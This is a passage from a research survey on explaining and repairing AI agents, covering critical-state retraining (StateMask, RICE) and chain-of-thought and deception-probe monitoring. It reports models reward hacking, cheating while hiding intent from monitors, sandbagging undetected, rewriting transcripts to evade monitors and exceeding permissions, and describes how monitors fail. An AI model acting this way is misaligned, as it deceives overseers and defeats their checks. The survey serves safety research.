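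In a few cases, hacking became less common but did not stop, because phrases left in the prompt still encouraged it. One described the model as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script, which made the model more likely to copy a hinted answer when the hint looked like such a script. Another encouraged jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' false beliefs with pseudoscience. Neither phrase is an instruction to cheat, so someone reading the edited prompt could easily think the repair was complete. The PAC-Man rules avoid this problem because a program carries them out literally, whereas a language model can respond to what a prompt only suggests.

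An optimised prompt can also omit a fault that the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt did not need an instruction to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for criticism more forcefully in the task itself. The prompt is therefore a better guide to what the search changed than to everything the model does. It can also contain irrelevant instructions, and Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to remove those that do not contribute to the reward.

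Such a prompt is even less reliable as an explanation of a model trained with reinforcement learning. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the prompt was probably missing some of what the trained model had learned. Showing GEPA examples of the trained model's behaviour narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) also reports that GEPA, starting from a defective prompt, lowered a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 23.81% to 13.50%, and criticises the search process as uninterpretable.

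GEPA does not reward prompts for looking harmless, so the search does not favour disguised exploits. A reader commenting on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* similarly argued that the method trains the model to use the readable text rather than evade it. This might change if a developer repeatedly optimised a prompt and deleted the exploits. Each round would remove the exploits the editor recognised and keep those it missed, so the prompt could gradually fill with phrases like the one about the grading script.

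## Retraining agents from the moments an explanation marks as critical

An explanation that marks critical time steps guides a repair by showing where the agent should practise. The agent still has to find better actions by trial and error, whereas the Super Mario patches and LEGIBLE's rules specified actions or goals. Such a repair can work even if the explanation marked the wrong time steps, because extra practice may help wherever it starts.

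### Finding the steps that matter

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, find the critical steps with a second network, the mask, which at each step either lets the agent take its own action or substitutes a random one. The agent itself does not change. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

| return with the mask − return without it |

A mask that never intervened would do this perfectly, so it must also randomise a minimum share of the steps. A step's importance is the probability that the mask leaves the agent's action alone. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by about 5% on average.

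Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplify the training. They assume that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own, in any state. Masking can then only lower the return, so the mask can simply maximise

agent's reward + α × (number of random actions)

Suppose α is 0.01. If a random action at some step would lower the return by 0.002, the mask gains by substituting one. If it would lower the return by 0.5, the mask keeps the agent's action. This version took 16.8% less time to train on average.

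The assumption is a problem for repair, because a faulty agent may do worse than random actions would in the states that need fixing. The mask would then raise the return by replacing the agent's mistake with a random action, and the step would get a low importance score. In the StateMask experiments, a mask that directly maximised the return gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents. RICE adds the bonus for random actions, and its explanations were about as faithful as StateMask's on the eight tasks tested.

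To score fidelity, they slide a window along a recorded episode and stop where the average importance is highest. They replay the episode up to that point, force random actions inside the window, and let the agent finish. The score is

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the window and L is the length of the episode. If a window covering 10% of the episode causes 40% of the largest possible change, the score is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If it causes only 10%, the score is 0. Both kinds of mask scored higher than randomly chosen steps in every task. The test disturbs the agent in the same way as the mask's own training, however, so it is not a fully independent check.

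### Restarting from the marked states

StateMask's repair replays episodes to the critical steps and continues training from there. It raised win rates in Pong and three other games by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. With probability p, RICE runs the original agent for an episode, finds the step with the highest importance, resets the simulator to that state and trains from there. Otherwise, it starts training from the usual beginning. Values of 0.25 or 0.5 for p generally worked best.

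RICE also rewards exploration, using a method called random network distillation. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, so the agent receives

task reward + λ × (prediction error)²

The bonus fades as a state becomes familiar.

A case study shows what each part contributes. The agent had to alter malicious programs until a detector no longer recognised them, which is a standard way to test detectors.

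| Training | Test starts from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Ordinary states | 33.8% |
| Continued training | Ordinary states | 38.8% |
| Critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| Critical states only | Ordinary states | 36.2% |
| Critical and ordinary states | Ordinary states | 58.4% |
| Critical and ordinary states, with exploration bonus | Ordinary states | 68.2% |

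The agent that practised only from critical states did much better when it started from those states than over a whole episode. A developer who tested it from those states would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for choosing starting states carefully. The gap between the returns of the best possible agent and the retrained one is at most

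ε / (1 − γ)² × the largest value of d\*(s) / μ(s) over all states s

Here d\*(s) is how often the best agent visits state s, and μ(s) is the probability that training starts there. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and ε limits how much the retrained agent could still gain by changing a single action. If the best agent spends 10% of its time in a state where only 1% of training episodes start, the ratio for that state is 10. A good set of starting states therefore covers the states a good agent would visit, which is different from correctly explaining the old agent. The argument that the mask gives better coverage than random choice assumes that a policy with a higher return always covers the best agent's states better. The researchers illustrate this assumption only for an environment with two states.

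### Marked states against random states

The most informative experiment keeps RICE's retraining method fixed and varies the explanation. The random version treats a randomly chosen state from the old agent's episode as critical. The first four tasks in the table use simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, an arm that reaches for a target and a running cheetah. The table shows average final rewards, except in the last row, which shows the success rate in per cent.

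| Task | Before | Continued training | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
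| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

On the robot tasks, retraining from random states produced 86% to 94% of the improvement that retraining from critical states did, and continuing the original training produced 76% to 95%. On Hopper, critical states beat random states by 15 points, which is less than the random version's standard deviation of 39. These repairs worked, but their success is very weak evidence that the mask had found the right steps.

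The order of the results is better evidence. The researchers also tried two other explainers, Integrated Gradients and a method called AIRS. On all four robot tasks, both did better than random choice and worse than the mask. The differences were small, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same order each time.

The choice of states mattered much more in the other four tasks. Retraining from random states produced at most 42% of the improvement there, and in network defence it left the agent worse than before. The driving result is also fairly convincing, since the gap between 17.0 and 11.7 is about three times the standard deviation of either figure.

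RICE needs an agent that already reaches some states worth restarting from. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the original agent often stayed near its starting point. None of the states it visited was a useful place to restart, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone.

### Which agent a critical step describes

A time step is critical only relative to a policy. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines criticality as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for n steps. The policy determines both the actions that are replaced and what the agent does afterwards. Retraining can therefore change how critical a state is even if the agent still takes the same action there. *Critical-State RL* (2026), which studies language models that use tools, also defines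 a critical state relative to a given policy.

Other researchers call a state critical when a better action there would help most. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this definition and describes a state that became critical because the starting policy was imperfect. The two definitions can classify the same state differently, and a repair can reverse both classifications. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where left earns 10 and right earns 0, so a random choice earns 5 on average.

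| Measure at the fork | Old agent, goes right | Repaired agent, goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a random action | −5 | 5 |
| Size of the change, in either direction | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from the best action | 10 | 0 |

Under the first measure, which RICE's mask approximates, the fork is critical only after the repair. Under the second, which is closer to StateMask's objective, it is critical both before and after. Under the third, it is critical only before. A report that calls the fork critical could therefore become true, stay true or become false after the repair, depending on which measure its author meant.

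RICE trains its mask on the original agent and does not retrain the mask after retraining the agent. The RICE paper reports no fidelity scores for the retrained agents, and the main text of *StateMask* reports none for patched agents. Nobody appears to have published these scores for either method.

Their examples suggest the check would be worthwhile. In one driving episode, the original car crossed two lanes into the path of another car, and the mask marked that moment as critical. The retrained car took a different route to its destination. In the malware case study, the original agent chose the same alteration 4,914 times out of 4,919. After the full RICE procedure, that alteration made up only 6 of 2,757 recorded choices. An explanation of which steps mattered for the old agent is of little use for understanding an agent that rarely takes those steps.

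A developer could check whether an explanation still holds after retraining by training a new mask on the retrained agent and scoring both masks on that agent's episodes. If the old mask scores well, its explanation still holds. If only the new mask does, the old explanation is stale. If neither does, the explainer no longer works on this agent. Training RICE's mask took from 22 minutes for HalfCheetah to about 25 hours for driving, so the check is practical in many cases. It would probably reveal staleness more often than obfuscation, since the agent gets no reward for changing what the mask marks.

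*CARL* (2025) selects states by the policy's own action entropy, a signal that takes less compute to obtain. It updates the policy only on actions taken in high-entropy states, where the policy spreads its probability over several actions. Entropy is easy to recompute after every update, but it falls once the agent has confidently learned the right action, even if a wrong action in that state would still be disastrous. Low entropy in the repaired agent would therefore not show that the state had stopped mattering.

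### True and shuffled explanations

RICE's random states are a control, like the arbitrary masks for image classifiers and the random rules for PAC-Man. In *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, Blakeman and Mareschal (2022) used a similar control when they passed one agent's explanation to other agents.

Their agents combine a neural network with a small store of memories, mostly of states whose value the network estimates badly. The agent values its current state as

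β × (value stored in the closest memory) + (1 − β) × (network's estimate)

where β is close to 1 if the state nearly matches the memory and falls towards 0 as they differ more. After training, the agent plays a test episode while the program records which memories it uses. The explanation is a list of those with β above 0.5, together with the action the agent took and the stored value. New agents start with this list fixed in memory and learn the rest of the task themselves.

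A third group of agents received a "shuffled" explanation, which contained the same number of memories chosen at random from those used in the test episode. In two grid worlds, where an agent walks to a goal and avoids penalty squares, agents with the true explanation solved the task in about 250 episodes. Those with the shuffled one did only slightly worse and learned much faster than agents that received nothing. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 agents per group, agents with the shuffled explanation did substantially worse than those with the true one.

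Without the shuffled group, the whole benefit in both tasks would have seemed to come from selecting key decisions. In the grid worlds, most of the benefit came from having any of a successful agent's memories. Even the shuffled lists contained real states with the actions a good agent had taken there, so the control tests whether the selection mattered but not whether the actions had to be right. Pairing each state with an action taken in a different state would test that.

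Blakeman and Mareschal also took explanations from an agent partway through its training. New agents given these explanations learned quickly but typically ended up with a lower reward. These explanations came from the partly trained agent's decisions in the same way as the later ones, so they could describe that agent just as accurately and still teach a poor strategy.

### Recomputing attributions throughout training

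Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach to RICE's fixed mask and recompute the explanation in every epoch. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates the return from each state. Li and colleagues use SHAP to calculate how much each feature of the state contributes to the critic's estimate. These attributions become weights, w, in the formula with which the actor compares the current state, s, with a stored one, s′:

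similarity = exp(−½ Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²)

If two states differ by 1 in a single feature, their similarity is 0.37 when that feature's weight is 2 and 0.95 when the weight is 0.1. The actor can therefore respond sharply to features with high attributions and only weakly to the rest. The critic that supplies the attributions does not use these weights, so errors in the attributions do not reinforce themselves.

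The experiments included two versions, one that accounts for correlations between features when computing SHAP and one that does not. The table gives average returns over ten runs. SAC is a standard method that uses neural networks.

| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP weights, ignoring correlations | −139.8 | 279.2 | 962.0 |
| SHAP weights, with correlations | −141.9 | 275.7 | 971.0 |
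| Equal weights | −693.1 | 264.9 | 956.6 |
| No SHAP | −719.0 | 263.9 | 953.6 |
| SAC | −160.5 | 313.5 | 3,763.6 |

The learned weights made a large difference on Pendulum, a small one on BipedalWalker and no clear difference on Ant, which has by far the most features. The comparison with equal weights shows that unequal weights can help, but not that the right features received the high weights. Shuffling the attributions among features during training would be a stronger control because it would test this.

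The attributions changed as the agents learned. In the Pendulum version that ignores correlations, angular velocity was at first the second most important of three features, but by the end it was the least important. An attribution from early in training would have been out of date by then, and recomputing it prevents this problem.

A recent attribution can still be unfaithful to the policy because it explains the critic's estimate of the return, not the actor's choice of action. For example, a low battery might lower a robot's expected return equally for every action, so it would matter to the critic without affecting which action is best. Li and colleagues judge interpretability by whether plots of the attributions make physical sense, which tests plausibility. They do not change individual features to see whether the trained actor's actions change accordingly.

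### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair supports an explanation only to the extent that the same repair would have failed with a false explanation. By that standard, the driving result is fairly good evidence that RICE's mask found something real about the agent before retraining, while the Hopper result is almost no evidence of that. Neither result is evidence about the agent after retraining.

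A true explanation can also fail to help with retraining. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case more training there is of little use.

The most convincing evidence for one of their explanations came from the code of the reward function rather than from retraining. In the malware task, the agent often repeated the same alteration and earned a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first one as important. This led the researchers to inspect the reward function. It compared the detector's latest score with the score at the start of the episode instead of the previous score, so useless repeats kept earning reward. They corrected this, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained a new agent, which succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% before and 57.5% with RICE. The tripled rewards may account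 for part of the gain, but the code independently shows that repeats could earn reward without achieving anything.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, want to measure usefulness for repair systematically. Their proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a language model that writes code a deliberately broken agent, its source code and one explainer. The model could run the explainer as often as its budget allowed, change the code and retrain the agent. A separate program that the model cannot alter would then calculate

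repair score = (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken)

from the performance of the repaired agent, the broken one and one that never had the fault, with scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. If these agents earn 80, 20 and 100, the score is 0.75.

The design has two controls. In one, the model gets no explainer and works from the code and the agent alone. If it scores 0.5 this way, the explainer in the example added only 0.25. In the other, the model gets a full description of the fault in plain language. Rachum and colleagues expect it to sometimes still fall short of a perfect score, because fixing a fault can be harder than finding it.

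One planned fault sets an agent's discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a grid with large and small treasures. A treasure worth 10 that is six steps away then counts for only 10 × 0.3⁶, or about 0.007, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away counts for 0.3. An explainer might correctly show that the agent prefers small treasures, and the model might then raise the reward for large ones and leave the discount factor unchanged. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explainer will make repairs worse for at least one fault, because it will draw attention to a real symptom rather than its cause.

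The August 2026 proposal reports no results, and its next step is a pilot run. A high score would not establish that an explanation was true, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method might raise the score by bypassing understanding. Neither control uses a shuffled explanation, so part of an explainer's score could come from the documentation and tools packaged with the explanation. Rachum and colleagues suggest testing this with longer and shorter versions of the package.

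The score also doesn't cover the explainer's output for the repaired agent. The benchmark could test this separately by running the explainer again after the repair, disturbing the features or time steps it marks, and checking whether the repaired agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

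## Penalising bad intentions in a reasoning model's chain of thought

The agents that RICE retrained gained nothing by changing what the mask marked as critical. A reasoning model, however, can gain by changing its explanation if developers use a second model to read its chain of thought and lower the reward whenever the text mentions cheating. The developers want the model to stop cheating, but it can also avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

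### What a chain of thought can reveal

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. Each token takes one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers, which allows only a limited amount of computation. The model can write down intermediate results and use them in later passes, so on a problem with many successive steps the text is part of the calculation. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview relied on hidden meanings in the wording of its reasoning. When researchers replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved maths problems as well as before.

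But a chain of thought can be incomplete even if nobody has penalised it, because reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rewards the answer, whatever the reasoning leaves out. Researchers have tested for omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question and checking whether a model that used the hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A long, detailed explanation is not a sign of a faithful one, since the model's unfaithful chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens and its faithful ones 1,439, according to IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time*.

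Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely. It claims only that Mythos Preview must do any reasoning missing from the text within single forward passes. This limits how elaborate an unwritten plan can be, but a simple decision to cheat may not need much computation.

### OpenAI's coding experiment

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini on programming tasks. The model had to edit existing code so that the code passed a set of tests. Flaws in the set-up let the model get credit for tests that never ran, so it could earn the reward without doing the work. During training, it learned to exploit these flaws systematically.

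The monitor, GPT-4o, was a weaker model than the agent. It read records of the agent's work and judged whether the agent was cheating. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, where the agent often stated plainly what it was about to do, and 60% when it could see only the agent's actions and outputs.

Baker and colleagues then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. In outline:

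reward = task reward − penalty if the monitor flags the chain of thought

A separate detector, which played no part in training, checked for the cheating itself. By the end of training, the monitor flagged almost nothing, but the separate detector still found a significant rate of cheating. The agent had learned to cheat without revealing its intention in the text, which is called obfuscation. The 95% detection rate no longer applied to the retrained agent.

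With a small amount of training against the monitor, the agent cheated less and completed more tasks properly. Obfuscation appeared with heavier training. The number of flags falls in both stages, so a developer who had only the monitor could not have told them apart. Baker and colleagues could because they already knew which kinds of cheating to look for. They recommend against strong pressure on the chain of thought, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour, which they call the monitorability tax.

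### Why the text can change instead of the behaviour

Suppose an agent can solve 30% of its tasks honestly and cheating always passes the tests. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 1 if it is flagged. The monitor flags 95% of the cheating the agent writes about, 5% of the cheating it does not write about, and no honest work.

| Behaviour | Average task reward | Average penalty | Total |
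|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the agent nearly always writes about its cheating at first, honest work gets more reward than a typical cheat, so cheating declines. But an unmentioned cheat gets about three times as much reward as honest work, so enough training will produce and reinforce such cheats even if they are rare at first. This would explain why Baker and colleagues saw a benefit first and obfuscation later.

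In this example, a penalty above 14 would make honest work the best choice. That would help only if the monitor kept catching 5% of the cheats that the model doesn't mention in its chain of thought, but training favours whatever lowers that rate.

A safer repair is to stop rewarding the cheating. With no task reward, the totals in the table become 0, −0.95 and −0.05, and honest work scores highest. Anthropic did something similar after Mythos Preview took destructive actions and exceeded its permissions during early internal use. It built new training environments that reward the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for completing the task, so covert misbehaviour gets no extra reward. Anthropic did not copy the internal settings where the problem had appeared, so those settings remained available as a held-out check.

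Another Anthropic test shows how a monitor's reliability depends on the number of attempts to get past it. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating that the monitor reliably detected, so that they would be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every kind of cheating still triggered enough flags to count as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the kinds of cheating no longer triggered enough flags. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. A test with one attempt would be a poor guide for a developer who does, since training involves far more attempts.

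### Feedback spillover

If the grader, the program or model that scores the agent's work, can't see the chain of thought, training puts no direct pressure on it. However, training on outputs alone can still change the chain of thought, an effect called feedback spillover. Drori, Marks, Woodside and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. Their models were rewarded for doing a task and penalised when a monitor found an unwanted behaviour in the output. The chains of thought became less revealing even though the monitor never saw them.

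One cause is that the same weights produce both the model's reasoning and its answers. A model that learns not to mention something in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

The other cause is the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. A standard update is

(task reward − output penalty) × (change that makes this chain of thought more likely + change that makes this output more likely)

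The output penalty therefore also makes the chain of thought before a penalised answer less likely. Suppose that a model mentions a forbidden hint in 80% of its answers when its reasoning mentions the hint, and in 10% when it does not. If each mention in an answer lowers the reward by 1, reasoning that omits the hint receives 0.7 more reward on average, even though the reasoning itself is not graded.

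Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. "Mind & Face" uses one model to write the chain of thought and another to write the output, so lessons about the output do not change the weights that produce the reasoning. "Reward targeting" keeps a single model but applies the output penalty only to the output:

task reward × (change for the chain of thought) + (task reward − output penalty) × (change for the output)

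In the hint example, this removes the 0.7 advantage for omitting the hint. The weights are still shared, so the model could still generalise from its answers to its reasoning. Drori and colleagues found that the remedies gave a better combination of task performance and readable reasoning than ordinary training.

A training penalty that doesn't involve a monitor may also make a model's chain of thought less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models in a coding environment with known vulnerabilities and told them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. One run used a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from the text it would originally have written. That model cheated with an unfaithful chain of thought, whereas a model trained without the penalty cheated with a faithful one. This may be because the original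 model would rarely have written about breaking the rule, so writing about it incurred a larger penalty, but two runs are not enough to establish this.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that spillover has affected released models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they do not distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for output, so pressure on one affects the other. Redwood thinks this matters more than the occasions when Anthropic accidentally graded chains of thought.

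### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Some developers have graded chains of thought deliberately. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced performance. In a later stage of training, DeepSeek-AI judged the reasoning as well as the answer for harmlessness.

Anthropic's policy is not to penalise bad intentions in the chain of thought, and Anthropic (2025) added to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its safety report on that model, that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Redwood nevertheless counts three cases in which the chain of thought was exposed to training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, an error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. A second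 error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic disclosed the second error in April 2026. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward could see the chain of thought. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August and described as lower bounds:

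| Model | Training episodes with an exposed chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than 8%, possibly because it covers only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

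Exposure may not have penalised honest reasoning in every one of these episodes. Some reward code may have ignored the extra text, though some graders were models that could have responded to it. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it reported a change on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to 3.8% in Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded in August that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview, but saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

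The SHADE-Arena result alone cannot establish the cause, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Training an otherwise identical model without the leak would be a better test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, interpretability tools applied to the model's activations indicated that it suspected it was being tested, though it did not write this down. This shows that the text omitted something relevant, but it does not show that grading caused the omission.

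Even after a developer stops grading chains of thought, new models can still learn habits that grading produced in older ones. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic had the model imitate transcripts from previous models, which had themselves learned from earlier ones. Some of the earliest models had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

Redwood argues that simple checks would have caught the larger leak. One is to inspect 100 random examples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of all examples are faulty, the chance of drawing none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But if a leak affects 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding at least one is about 1%. To check many more samples, one can alter the chain of thought, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Webull, an investment site, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to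 reduce exposure to below 0.1%.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of error and found that graders had also seen chains of thought during the training of several of its models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's investigation. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

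OpenAI found no measurable difference between graders' scores with and without access to the chain of thought. Its main measure of how well a monitor can read the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, as a check and again found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

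Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader lowered the reward each time, the penalty would affect only 0.0015% of all episodes (Redwood's own calculation is ten times too high), too few to change the average scores. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the wish, and the general measure of readability might not change. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at about 3%.

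Even a weak effect could matter because the training is so large. Redwood guesses that it involved ten trillion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the affected episodes, those episodes would contain

1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the training of any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded, but noted that rare admissions might disappear sooner. Redwood asked for experiments that target those admissions directly.

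### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that avoiding direct grading of the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it informative about misbehaviour. OpenAI says in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is fairly confident no significant grading pressure acted on the model's chain of thought. Yet the chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

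OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what a model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could see everything and, for most lengths of text, when it read only the reasoning. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions. Much of the decline came from shorter or empty chains of thought. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length. In two others, the gap remained because Astra gave reasons that sounded independent for answers that the researchers had influenced by changing the task.

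Astra also has much more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In an earlier post, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

This control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The cause may be spillover from training on outputs, or Astra may have less need to write its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. If Astra does need to write less, a short chain of thought may mean that it did more of its reasoning inside its forward passes,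 without any pressure to hide it.

What a monitor can still detect depends on how much written reasoning a task requires. OpenAI told Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems, each needing at least 1,000 tokens, while working on code. A monitor that could see everything always detected this. Deliberately choosing a wrong answer requires little written reasoning, and when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test and avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

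In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave, so they measure its ability to hide misbehaviour more than its tendency to misbehave. But in one of them, the monitor caught every successful attack when Astra wasn't told that a monitor would read its reasoning. Telling it this made detection substantially less likely.

### Current positions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought as a core goal. The Astra system card adds that OpenAI will not accept a decline in this ability beyond some unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, and training methods that encourage readable reasoning without rewarding concealment.

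Anthropic says it does not train against monitors of chains of thought or activations, except in the leaks and when it selected some training transcripts using filters that could read the reasoning. It is more sceptical than OpenAI about relying on chains of thought, and holds that reading them is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's safety argument for Mythos Preview did not depend much on reading the model's reasoning.

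*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, urges developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning remains and to consider this when choosing how to train them. This advice is broader than a ban on grading the reasoning text. Redwood Research likewise warns against focusing too much on such a ban, because spillover and imitation of earlier models could plausibly do more damage than the small amounts of accidental grading found so far.

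## Penalising a coding model when a deception probe fires

A chain-of-thought monitor can detect only what the model writes, whereas a deception probe reads the model's activations. A developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward, hoping that deception is harder to keep out of the activations than out of the text. As with a chain-of-thought monitor, the penalty can fall without the model becoming honest.

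### Honest models and two kinds of obfuscation

Early studies of this problem used artificial settings that rewarded models directly for harmful output. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) instead used programming tasks in which a model can earn the reward by hardcoding the test cases. Suppose a program should add up the digits of a number, and a visible test checks that 47 gives 11. A program that returns 11 for 47 and nothing useful for other numbers passes this test. Presenting that program as a solution is deceptive.

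A deception probe learns from labelled examples of honest and deceptive text. The examples that Taufeeque and colleagues used include lies, flattery and deliberately poor work, so the probe is meant to recognise deception in general, not one trick in one kind of program. In outline, the reward is then

R = task reward − c × probe score

where c sets the weight of the penalty. A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, acts alongside it.

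Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. The model may remain honest. It may write deceptive text while its activations change so that they no longer trigger the probe ("obfuscated activations"). Or it may write a kind of deceptive text that the probe does not flag ("obfuscated policy").

The probe's score on the trained model is low in all three cases. To tell them apart, a developer can check the code with tests the model has not seen, then run the probe on the original model's activations while that model reads the trained model's text.

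| Outcome | Does the code cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | No | Low | Low |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Low | Low |

### The two terms of the gradient

The two kinds of obfuscation correspond to two terms in the gradient of the reward. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, r(y) the task reward for that text and s(y) its probe score. The average reward is

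J = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − c × s(y)), summed over all texts y

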